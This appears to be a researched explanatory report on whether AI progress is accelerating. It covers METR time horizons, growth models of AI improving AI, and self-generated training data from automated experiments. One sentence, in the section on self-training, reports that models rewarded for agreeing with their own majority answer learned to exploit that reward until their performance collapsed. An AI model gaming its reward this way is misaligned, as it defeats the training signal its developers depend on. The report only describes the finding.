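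Lewis also questions whether progress sped up in 2024. Developers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning just as reasoning models arrived. He finds that these tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could make steady progress look faster. METR's suite has a similar divide between its very short tasks and its longer ones. He calls this argument far from conclusive, and it mainly affects comparisons with the years before 2024. All the models in the table had already passed METR's shortest tasks, so the divide can't easily explain the fast growth since early 2025.

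### What doubles when the horizon doubles

METR's corrected time horizon estimates are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain between these two models, released less than three months apart, would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that, and Lewis uses the example to argue that the horizon can't be a direct measure of capability.

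A doubled horizon doesn't mean twice the output either. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or copies of a model could share the problems. A long task in METR's sense is one that is hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes another fault. A company could double its output by running twice as many copies of the same model, with no change in the horizon. A model with a longer horizon may add little output if most of the work comes in short pieces.

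Economic value is a third possible measure of capability. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Doubling the length of the tasks a model can do therefore doesn't necessarily double the price of the work it can do.

Revenue at least has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that it doubles. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Those rates imply doubling every 7.2, 5.4 and 4 months. These doubling times are strikingly similar to those for the time horizon, but that may be a coincidence. Revenue can double without any change in the model, because it also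 depends on prices, on how many customers have heard of the product and on how many chips a company can get.

### How the horizon could become infinite

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at every step. It will finish a 69-step task about half the time. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.5%, it can finish a 138-step task equally often, and at 0.25% it can finish a 277-step task. The horizon has doubled twice, while the success rate per step has risen from 99% to 99.75%. Small improvements in reliability can therefore produce large changes in the horizon.

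Now suppose the agent learns to notice and repair its mistakes, so that longer tasks give it more chances to recover as well as more chances to go wrong. If it misunderstands 30% of tasks at the start and fixes everything that goes wrong after that, it will succeed on 70% of tasks of any length. Its success rate never falls to 50%, so its 50% horizon is infinite, even though it still fails on three tasks in ten.

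Something like this already happens with questions about videos. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, the model would still answer half the questions correctly for videos over 1,000 minutes long. METR doesn't treat this length as a time horizon, because a question about a long video often takes no more steps than one about a short video. METR leaves out results where length has so little effect on success.

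Software tasks haven't reached that point, but many people expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially as agents approach it. In Todd's version, an agent with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks should also be able to handle tasks of several months. A reader of his essay objects that a junior developer who can complete a feature over several weeks can't automatically lead a project of a million lines of code over several years. If the longest projects need judgement that shorter ones don't, the success rate will keep falling with length and the horizon will stay finite.

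### Other kinds of work

In that 2025 study, METR ran few new experiments to estimate horizons in other fields. It took nine existing benchmarks with public scores, estimated how long people need to answer the questions, and fitted the same kind of curve it uses for software. Where a benchmark published only one overall score per model, METR had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so those estimates are rough. It used a separate method for Tesla's driving software.

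| Kind of work | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

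Progress was exponential or slightly faster wherever METR could measure it, so the software result isn't a fluke. But the rates differ too much for a single doubling time to describe them all. In two years, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows about 2.3-fold.

Models that use computers have improved at a similar rate to those that answer science questions, but they are much less capable. The 50-fold gap is about five and a half doublings, which put them around two years behind even with rapid progress. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to them.

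This evidence comes from a narrow range of work. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks barely test the skills those jobs require. It also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field.

Newer figures from inside OpenAI support the same conclusion. Naam reports that over the first seven months of 2026, the company's models completed research tasks of about 15 minutes without human help 80% of the time, and July was no better than the average. Using Epoch AI's five-point rule, he estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol should complete METR tasks 16 times as long, about four hours, at the same success rate.

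The comparison is imperfect, as Naam says, because the tasks are different. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and may give better models harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, a horizon that stays flat for months is hard to reconcile with a law that covers capabilities in general. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

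### Whether 50% is too low a bar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry's claims, objects to the 50% bar because a model can reach it while failing half the time. How much this matters depends on how easily users can check the results. If a user can quickly test whether a program works, they can try again after a failure, and five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But attempts at the same task aren't independent, and more of them wouldn't have helped much on the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. When nobody can easily check the result, a model that is wrong half the time may be worse than no model.

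Requiring a higher success rate gives much shorter time horizons. Using its old tasks, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and only 27 minutes for 80%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the estimates were at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

The usual reply is that the bar changes the level and leaves the growth rate alone. METR says that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and expects the same at higher success rates. METR's curve shows when this is true:

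80% horizon = 50% horizon / 4^(1/β)

If β, the steepness of the curve, stays the same, the two horizons differ by a constant factor and double at the same rate. If the curve flattens over time, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the other.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons did widen for a while. The 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% one in METR's original paper, almost 11 times as long for Opus 4.5, and about 14 times as long for Opus 4.6, for which Todd gives figures of 14 hours and one hour. Between those two models, the 50% horizon grew about 2.5-fold and the 80% horizon only 40%, according to Lewis.

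Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Based on the ratio in METR's paper, its 80% horizon would be 10 to 15 minutes.

| Period | Doubling time at 50% | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (9 months) | 4 months | 6 to 11 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview (14 months) | 3.6 months or less | 3.4 to 4 months |

The reply holds for the second period but not the first. At the end of 2025, one could have concluded that reliable performance was improving no faster than Ray's Law, and possibly more slowly. Mythos Preview closed the gap, but one model is weak evidence of a trend. Its 80% figure, three hours, is easier to trust than its 50% figure because it is well within the range of METR's tasks.

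The reply is weaker for very high success rates, which matter most for unsupervised work. Extending the fitted curves to 99% gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 17 seconds and Opus 4.6 one of about 20 seconds, which is almost no progress in a year. These numbers are extremely sensitive to β, and METR has too few suitable tasks to measure a 99% horizon properly. METR expects the trend to be similar there, but this is therefore untested.

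### Ray's Law with a unit

The self-improvement argument first assumes that there is a scale on which capability can double. This is true of task length but not of capability in general, so Wang's sentence can be corrected by stating what doubles. Task length is measured by how long a skilled newcomer needs to complete a self-contained software task. The length of tasks that the best AI agents could complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and has doubled about every three to five months since 2024. At an 80% success rate, task lengths are roughly five to fourteen times shorter but have grown at a similar rate over the longest period available. Doubling times for other kinds of work have ranged from two to 20 months.

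## When AI that improves AI can hold or raise the pace

Progress can slow even while AI systems help build better ones, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A self-improvement loop can hold the pace on its own only if AI's contribution to research grows at least as fast as the difficulty of the work. Current estimates suggest the loop isn't that strong yet, but a weaker loop can still raise the pace while companies keep adding researchers and chips.

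### Assisted research, automated research and the loop

In AI-assisted research, people decide what to try and AI does parts of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this developed inside the company. Between 2023 and 2025, people asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied them into a text editor. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files.

In fully automated research, AI does every task, from choosing the question to checking the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers research automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those made by human researchers, at the same cost. A company could reach that point and still employ people because of regulation or because it is slow to change.

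A self-improvement loop exists as soon as better AI speeds up work on the next AI, even without full automation. An AI company whose engineers get useful help from coding agents already has one. Whether the loop can hold or raise the pace of progress depends on how strong it is.

The term "recursive self-improvement" hides this difference. METR (2026) notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for growth faster than exponential. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, uses "weak recursion" for a technology that is a key input into its own production. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test. It requires every system in a series to help build the next, and each new system to be better at finding improvements, so that it needs less work for a similar gain or achieves a larger gain with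 the same resources.

Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. The statistician I. J. Good took the opposite view in 1965, writing that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion doesn't follow if ideas become harder to find.

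### Slowing, steady and accelerating progress

If AI takes over the research, doubling times can lengthen, so progress continues but falls behind Ray's Law. They can also stay at seven months, which holds the pace, or shrink, which accelerates progress.

World population is a long-run example of accelerating growth. Its doublings since the year 0 took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*). More people could grow more food and also think of better ways to grow it. Population growth has since slowed, and Davidson and colleagues expect any accelerating process to eventually slow as it nears physical limits.

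Progress can also speed up because companies spend more, without much help from AI. To separate the two causes, Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that would continue even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. This standard is much harder to meet than progress being faster than it was last year.

### The growth model

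The economist Charles Jones published the usual model in 1995 to explain economic growth in general. Applied to AI, it describes software efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2's performance in basic training by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is about one doubling of efficiency every nine months.

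The model is:

growth rate of S = c · L^λ · S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the growth rate rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort multiplies the growth rate by only 1.41, because some researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.

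The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same research effort produces half the growth rate after S has doubled. If β is 0, progress never gets harder.

While people do the research, S can keep a constant doubling time only if research effort grows exponentially. The extra effort has to cancel the extra difficulty, which happens when:

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of S

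The growth rate of S is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. This ratio is the return to research, r. If effort doubles every year, software efficiency doubles every year when r is 1 and every two years when r is 0.5. Researchers can estimate r from past growth without knowing λ and β separately.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to S. Replacing L with S in the model gives:

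growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1, because λ is then larger than β. They stay the same length if r is exactly 1 and get longer if r is below 1.

### A seven-month doubling under three assumptions

The table starts from a first doubling of seven months and sets β to 1, so that r equals λ.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
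|---|---|---|---|
| First four doublings (months) | 7, 6.1, 5.3, 4.6 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7, 8.6, 10.6, 13.1 |
| Total growth after two years | 19× | 10.8× | 7× |
| Total growth after four years | over 50,000× | 116× | 24× |

After two years, the highest figure is less than three times the lowest, but after four years it is more than 2,000 times as large. Early on, it would therefore be hard to tell which case applied, especially because time horizon measurements are so noisy.

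A λ of 1.2 is unusual, because it means researchers gain more from working alongside one another than they lose through duplication. But r can exceed 1 even when λ is below 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, and the doublings take 7, 6.5, 6.1 and 5.7 months. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions of the toy example at the start. The version in which each doubling took three times as much work as the last corresponds to an r of 0.63, and the version in which it took one and a half times as much corresponds to an r of 1.71.

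*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This evidence of diminishing returns makes acceleration less likely, but it shows only that β is above zero. Progress slows only if β is also larger than λ.

AI researchers might lose a lot of efficiency by working in parallel, because a company would add many at once by running more copies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 Epoch AI report in which Phil Trammell argued that limits on parallel work could delay runaway growth even after AI takes over research. Cunningham and colleagues point to an experiment in which METR paid for increasing amounts of agent work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap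 improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human work kept producing gains for longer. Making each AI researcher think faster would avoid some of the losses, since it doesn't add more workers to coordinate.

With λ at 1.2, the doubling times add up to about 54 months, after which the model gives infinite software efficiency. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He focuses on the generation time, which is how long one pass through the loop takes. If each new generation took at least a month to build, infinitely many generations could not fit in a finite time. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each generation might bring a larger gain than the last.

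### When AI does only part of the work

Companies will probably automate most research tasks before they automate all of them. Suppose that AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the remaining 20% takes as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so the speed-up is:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed five. If AI could do 95% of the work ten times faster, the speed-up would be 6.9. The few tasks that people still do therefore limit the speed-up far more than their share of the work suggests.

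The same arithmetic applies to what the research improves. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total computing is the sum of what two necessary processes use, where AI is good at improving only one of them. If each process uses half the computing and AI makes one ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. They call the result a growth spurt, because progress is fast until the other process uses nearly all the computing. A process can also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum can become at most twice as efficient.

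A one-off speed-up also wears off in the growth model. Consider a case where λ and β are 1 and human effort has been growing fast enough to double software efficiency every seven months. If AI makes research 3.6 times faster and then stops improving, the doubling time initially drops to about two months. It then drifts back towards seven months because the easier ideas run out sooner. Software efficiency ends up 3.6 times higher than it would otherwise have been, which is a lead of about 13 months at the old pace.

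To raise the pace permanently, AI has to contribute more as it improves. Suppose research effort grows by a factor of 2^*a* each time software efficiency doubles. The exponent *a* is 0 when AI contributes nothing and 1 when AI does all the research, as in the table. The growth rate is proportional to S^(*a*λ−β), so the loop can hold the pace by itself only if *a* × r is at least 1.

Below that threshold, the loop still adds to growth that comes from outside. If human effort and computing for research keep growing steadily, and *a* stays constant, software efficiency settles at this rate:

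growth rate with the loop = growth rate without it / (1 − a × r)

Suppose software efficiency would double every seven months without help from AI. A loop with a strength of 0.2 would eventually shorten that to 5.6 months, and one with a strength of 0.5 would shorten it to 3.5 months. With either loop, if the outside growth stopped, each doubling would take longer than the last.

So the claim that AI will "sustain or even accelerate" progress is much easier to defend if companies also continue to expand.

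### What past research suggests about r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI did all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. In the growth model, this sets *a* to 1, so whether AI can hold or raise the pace depends only on *r*.

Eth and Davidson took their estimates mostly from Epoch AI, which had compared improvements in several kinds of software with the growth in research on them.

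| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs for solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to the estimate for image recognition, but even that is uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field, which ignores changes in their quality and access to computers. The estimate also concerns the cost of training a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using a trained system.

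The figure for algorithms in general is the least reliable. Efficiency improved by a median of 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4, but most of those programmers weren't looking for better algorithms.

Eth and Davidson then adjust r for gains the data don't measure. Better ways of using a trained model multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. New capabilities might double it again, because they make AI more useful without making it cheaper. These adjustments bring their best guess to between 1 and 4, which they then lower to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had a growing supply of computing when they made the past improvements.

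The final range includes both acceleration and slowdown, and the adjustments rest mostly on judgement. A later estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, leaving aside human decisions to slow down. The evidence makes acceleration after full automation plausible, but does little to show that it is likely.

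Progress could be fast even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson think that a huge number of automated researchers might at first double software efficiency every month or two. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software efficiency would grow about 30-fold in less than a year, compared with 3.3-fold in a full year at the pace of Ray's Law. The doubling time wouldn't exceed seven months until the eighth doubling, which would start about 20 months after automation. If r were 3 instead, the four doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

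A constant doubling time requires r to be almost exactly 1, which might seem unlikely. Eth and Davidson suggest that people could keep the doubling time close to constant by slowing AI down when progress seems too fast and removing restrictions when it seems too slow. They compare this to how governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

AI could improve hardware as well as software. Davidson and colleagues consider AI that designs better chips, and AI and robots that build more of them. For chip design they estimate an r of about 4, before a further reduction for physical limits. They think the chip design loop has about a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, and the chip production loop about 80%. For these two and the software loop together, they estimate about 90%. These are rough judgements, and the hardware loops need factories and equipment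 as well as ideas.

### How strong the loop is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask about the AI that companies use now, so they have to estimate *a* as well as *r*. They split *a* into two steps, from software efficiency to capability and from capability to research effort.

They take r as about 1 because software efficiency has been tripling every year, and so, roughly, have the number of staff at leading AI companies and the number of AI chips. They measure capability with the ECI, which rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.72. They assume that better software has the same effect as more training compute. The loop then reaches the threshold if one more ECI point raises research effort by about 15%, because 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

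The actual figure comes from comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear gain in productivity from AI. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

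They conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening. Its strength in the terms used above is about 0.56, so it would need to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain acceleration.

That figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and note that labour is only one input to research. The next table puts other values into their formula and keeps everything else the same. The lower productivity gains come from a METR survey of technical workers. The last row assumes that labour makes up about a third of research effort, the same as salaries' estimated share of the cost of developing a model.

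| Gain over 16 ECI points | Rise in research effort per point | Strength of the loop | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× in all research | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8× |
| 2× in all research | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6× |
| 1.4× in all research | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3× |
| 4× in labour only | 3% | 0.19 | 5.3× |

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The last two rows fall within that range, although his estimate looks far more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues' result. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers and how much of research is labour. Naam also stresses diminishing returns and that AI can finish only short research tasks without help. A lower r would weaken the loop in every row.

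The value of r is so uncertain that the result could reverse. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency has grown, and dividing each by the same growth in research effort gives very different values of r.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r, if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|
| 1.5× (small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5× (the largest models) | 0.8 |
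| 3× (the value that they use) | 1 |
| 3.5× (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10× (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 |

With an r of 2.1, a fourfold productivity gain would give the loop a strength of about 1.2, above the threshold. But this value of r combines a recent estimate of progress with an older estimate of effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower than the value in the table.

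An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first ten points and again over the last six, the total gain would still be fourfold, but the gain per point would have risen from about 7% to 12%, putting the loop much closer to the threshold. METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic offers more direct evidence on recent acceleration, but acceleration doesn't make a loop self-sustaining if it is still below the threshold.

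Eth and Davidson can be right about r even if today's loop is weak, because they assume that AI does all the research, while the other two estimates are for AI that helps people do it. With an r of 1.2, the loop would be above the threshold under full automation, but its strength would be only 0.68 with the response that Cunningham and colleagues calculate for current AI. The remaining disagreement is about whether r will still be above 1 when full automation arrives. The main obstacles are fixed compute and long training runs.

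All of these figures are imprecise. In their July note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam also says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### From software efficiency to capability

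The growth model and r concern software efficiency, while Ray's Law concerns capability, so applying a result about one to the other requires assuming a conversion between them.

Davidson and colleagues count an improvement in capability as one doubling of software if it helps AI do research as much as halving the AI's running cost would. This is a sensible unit for studying the feedback loop of AI improving AI, but it doesn't measure how much longer a task the improved AI could complete.

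Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 implies that one doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. By Epoch AI's five-point rule, that equals about 0.9 doublings of the time horizon.

Past progress provides a rough check on the conversion. If software efficiency triples every year, it adds about 7 ECI points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds another 9 to 10. The total is 16 to 18 points a year, slightly above the 14 that Epoch AI measured from September 2024. By the same conversion, better software alone would double the time horizon about every 8.4 months, slightly slower than Ray's Law.

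However, the calculation assumes that better software helps by the same factor at every scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements have instead helped large training runs much more than small ones, so some of the apparent gains from better software may have depended on growing compute. In the extreme case they describe, new algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them, so capability would stop growing if compute did, however good the algorithms became. They also suggest that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because compute was growing, and could look for other kinds if it stopped.

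The conversion could also change as AI improves. In the earlier accelerating case, software doublings take 7, 6.1, 5.3 and 4.6 months. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon needs one doubling of software, and each later one needs 20% more than the last. The first four doublings of the time horizon would then each take about seven months, so METR's chart would show Ray's Law continuing even though software was accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues think the conversion has been roughly constant so far, because the ECI has risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But that evidence again assumes that better software and more compute have the same effect.

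Even a stable conversion might not apply to all capabilities. The loop requires AI that is good at finding better algorithms, not at law, nursing or management. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think any self-sustaining acceleration in the near term would more likely be narrow, concentrated in programming, mathematics and other work that software can check. The time horizon for software tasks could then double faster and faster while broader capabilities grew at their old pace, unless a system built for narrow research discovered something more general, such as a way for AI to learn from very few examples.

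## Automated experiments as a source of training data

Automated experiments can add useful training data where software can easily check the results, mainly in programming, formal mathematics and algorithm design. In these fields, models have improved by practising on tasks they set themselves, though the gains tend to level off. The case for using them is much weaker where checking a result requires a laboratory or a human judge.

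### How an experiment becomes training data

In an automated experiment, a model starts with a task or a hypothesis, such as "this change will make the program faster". It then writes code, a proof or instructions for an instrument. A checker outside the model determines the result. Unit tests show whether a program does what it should, a proof checker shows whether every step of a proof follows, and a simulator or laboratory instrument shows what happens under given conditions. The system saves the task, the attempt and the result, and developers train the next model on the successful or informative records.

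In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built this loop for short Python programs, with one model in two roles. As the proposer, the model might write a program that adds up the two largest numbers in a list, and give it the list 4, 9, 2. Python runs the program and returns 13. It also screens out programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. As the solver, the model then sees part of this record and has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several examples. Python checks the answer.

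The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns nothing if the solver's attempts all succeed or all fail. Otherwise it earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, so a task that the solver gets right once in four attempts earns 0.75. This pushes the proposer towards tasks that are hard but possible. Training on both rewards changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the cycle starts again with a slightly different model.

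A model can also train on its own text with no outside check. If it wrongly guessed that the program above returns 15, it would learn its own mistake, whereas running the program in Python would give the correct result, which the model may not have known. Agreement among a model's own answers is a poor substitute for a checker. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study that rewarded models for matching their own majority answer. The models improved at first, but with longer training they learned to exploit the reward and their performance suddenly collapsed.

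### Why each doubling of the data helps less

Developers can add the records to the text used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A standard formula describes how the model's errors shrink as it gets larger and sees more text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, credit it to a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, which introduced the Chinchilla model:

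L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of the model's average error per token, so lower is better.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- N is the number of parameters, another name for the model's weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- A and B are constants that set the size of the errors due to a limited model and limited data.
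- α and β are constants that set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow. This β is unrelated to the ones in METR's curve and the growth model.

The Chinchilla estimate of β was 0.28. Doubling the data therefore cuts the data term, B/D^β, by about 18% (2^(−0.28) ≈ 0.82). Halving the term takes about 12 times as much data (2^(1/0.28) ≈ 12).

| Training data | Share of the data term that remains |
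|---|---|
| 2× | 82% |
| 4× | 68% |
| 12× | 50% |
| 100× | 28% |
| 1,000× | 14% |

If automated experiments doubled the training data every seven months, the data term of the loss would take about 25 months to halve, and the other two terms wouldn't shrink at all. The data term may shrink this slowly because a model picks up common patterns early, and most further text repeats them. Halving it takes about 12 times the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model of the same size would also need about 12 times the computing.

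All of this describes pretraining on text and may not carry over to learning from experience. The formula counts tokens and assumes that new data resemble the old. In reinforcement learning, the value of a task also depends on what the model can already do. Many methods compare a model's better attempts at a task with its worse ones, so the model learns nothing from a task where every attempt gets the same score.

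*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang et al., 2026) measured how common such tasks are. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter coding model planted bugs in real software, and another made four attempts to repair each one. The second copy failed every attempt at 47 of the 63 tasks and succeeded every time at three. Only the other 13, about one in five, produced the mix of successes and failures that the training method needs. An experimenter could therefore expand its training set quickly while adding few useful examples. But it can also choose tasks that suit the model, which isn't possible when collecting ordinary text, so the exponent for learning from experience might be better or worse than 0.28.

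### Models that set their own tasks

Zhao and colleagues started their loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They then tested the models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on a curated set of problems scored 48.6. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

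A loop confined to a Python interpreter also gives a model little to discover. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare it to a person who learns only by typing into an interpreter. That person could master every detail of Python and still know nothing about what real software projects contain. The team, most of them at Meta, therefore gave their 32-billion-parameter model real projects to work on. The model plants a bug, writes tests that define it, and tries to repair it. Some of its failed repairs become new, more complex bugs.

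After training, the model resolved 10.4 percentage points more of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points more in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a version trained on issue descriptions and tests supplied by people. This is good evidence for the premise, because the model had practised only on bugs defined by tests, while the benchmark issues were in ordinary language.

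Liang and colleagues saw a much smaller gain from their own implementation of the method, which used a different model and started from 101 real issues. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, about as much as scores normally vary between evaluation runs. Wei and colleagues started from a version of their model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which probably left more room for improvement.

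The score reached 31.7% when Liang and colleagues added a stronger model as a teacher and chose tasks according to the gap between the two models. The teacher solved 17 of the 47 tasks that the student had always failed, and the student could learn from those solutions. But the teacher scored 38.5%, so some of the gain came from a model that was already better. The developer of the world's best model has no stronger teacher to use, so 29.1% is the more relevant figure for the self-improvement argument.

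Some automated experimenters don't produce a better model. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Gemini models propose changes to a program, automated evaluators score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The Decoder reports that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, but the saving came from tuning the training code and added no training data. The models' weights stay fixed during the search. *HarnessTTT* (2026) points out that systems with fixed weights have to find good designs from scratch for each task.

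*ThetaEvolve* (2025) adds the missing step by training a small model on the results of its own search. The trained model improved programs faster than the original did on a circle-packing problem, and it also did better on other problems it hadn't trained on. Using a model's own experiments to improve it is close to what Allison and Herzog describe, though this was on a very small scale.

### EdgeBench and learning within a run

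The largest study of agents learning from experience is Zhu, Zhou and colleagues' *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance. Five leading models worked for 12 hours at a time on 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Agents could test their work locally and submit it to a hidden judge as they went. They worked for about 38,000 hours in total.

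Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely followed this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^k)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time to reach half that ceiling, and k sets how steeply the score rises. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the remaining scores to within about a point. Scores on individual tasks were far less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Other S-shaped curves fitted the averages nearly as well, so the evidence that scores level off is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

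Here too, the gains from additional experience shrank. Claude Opus 4.8, the top scorer, had 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve.

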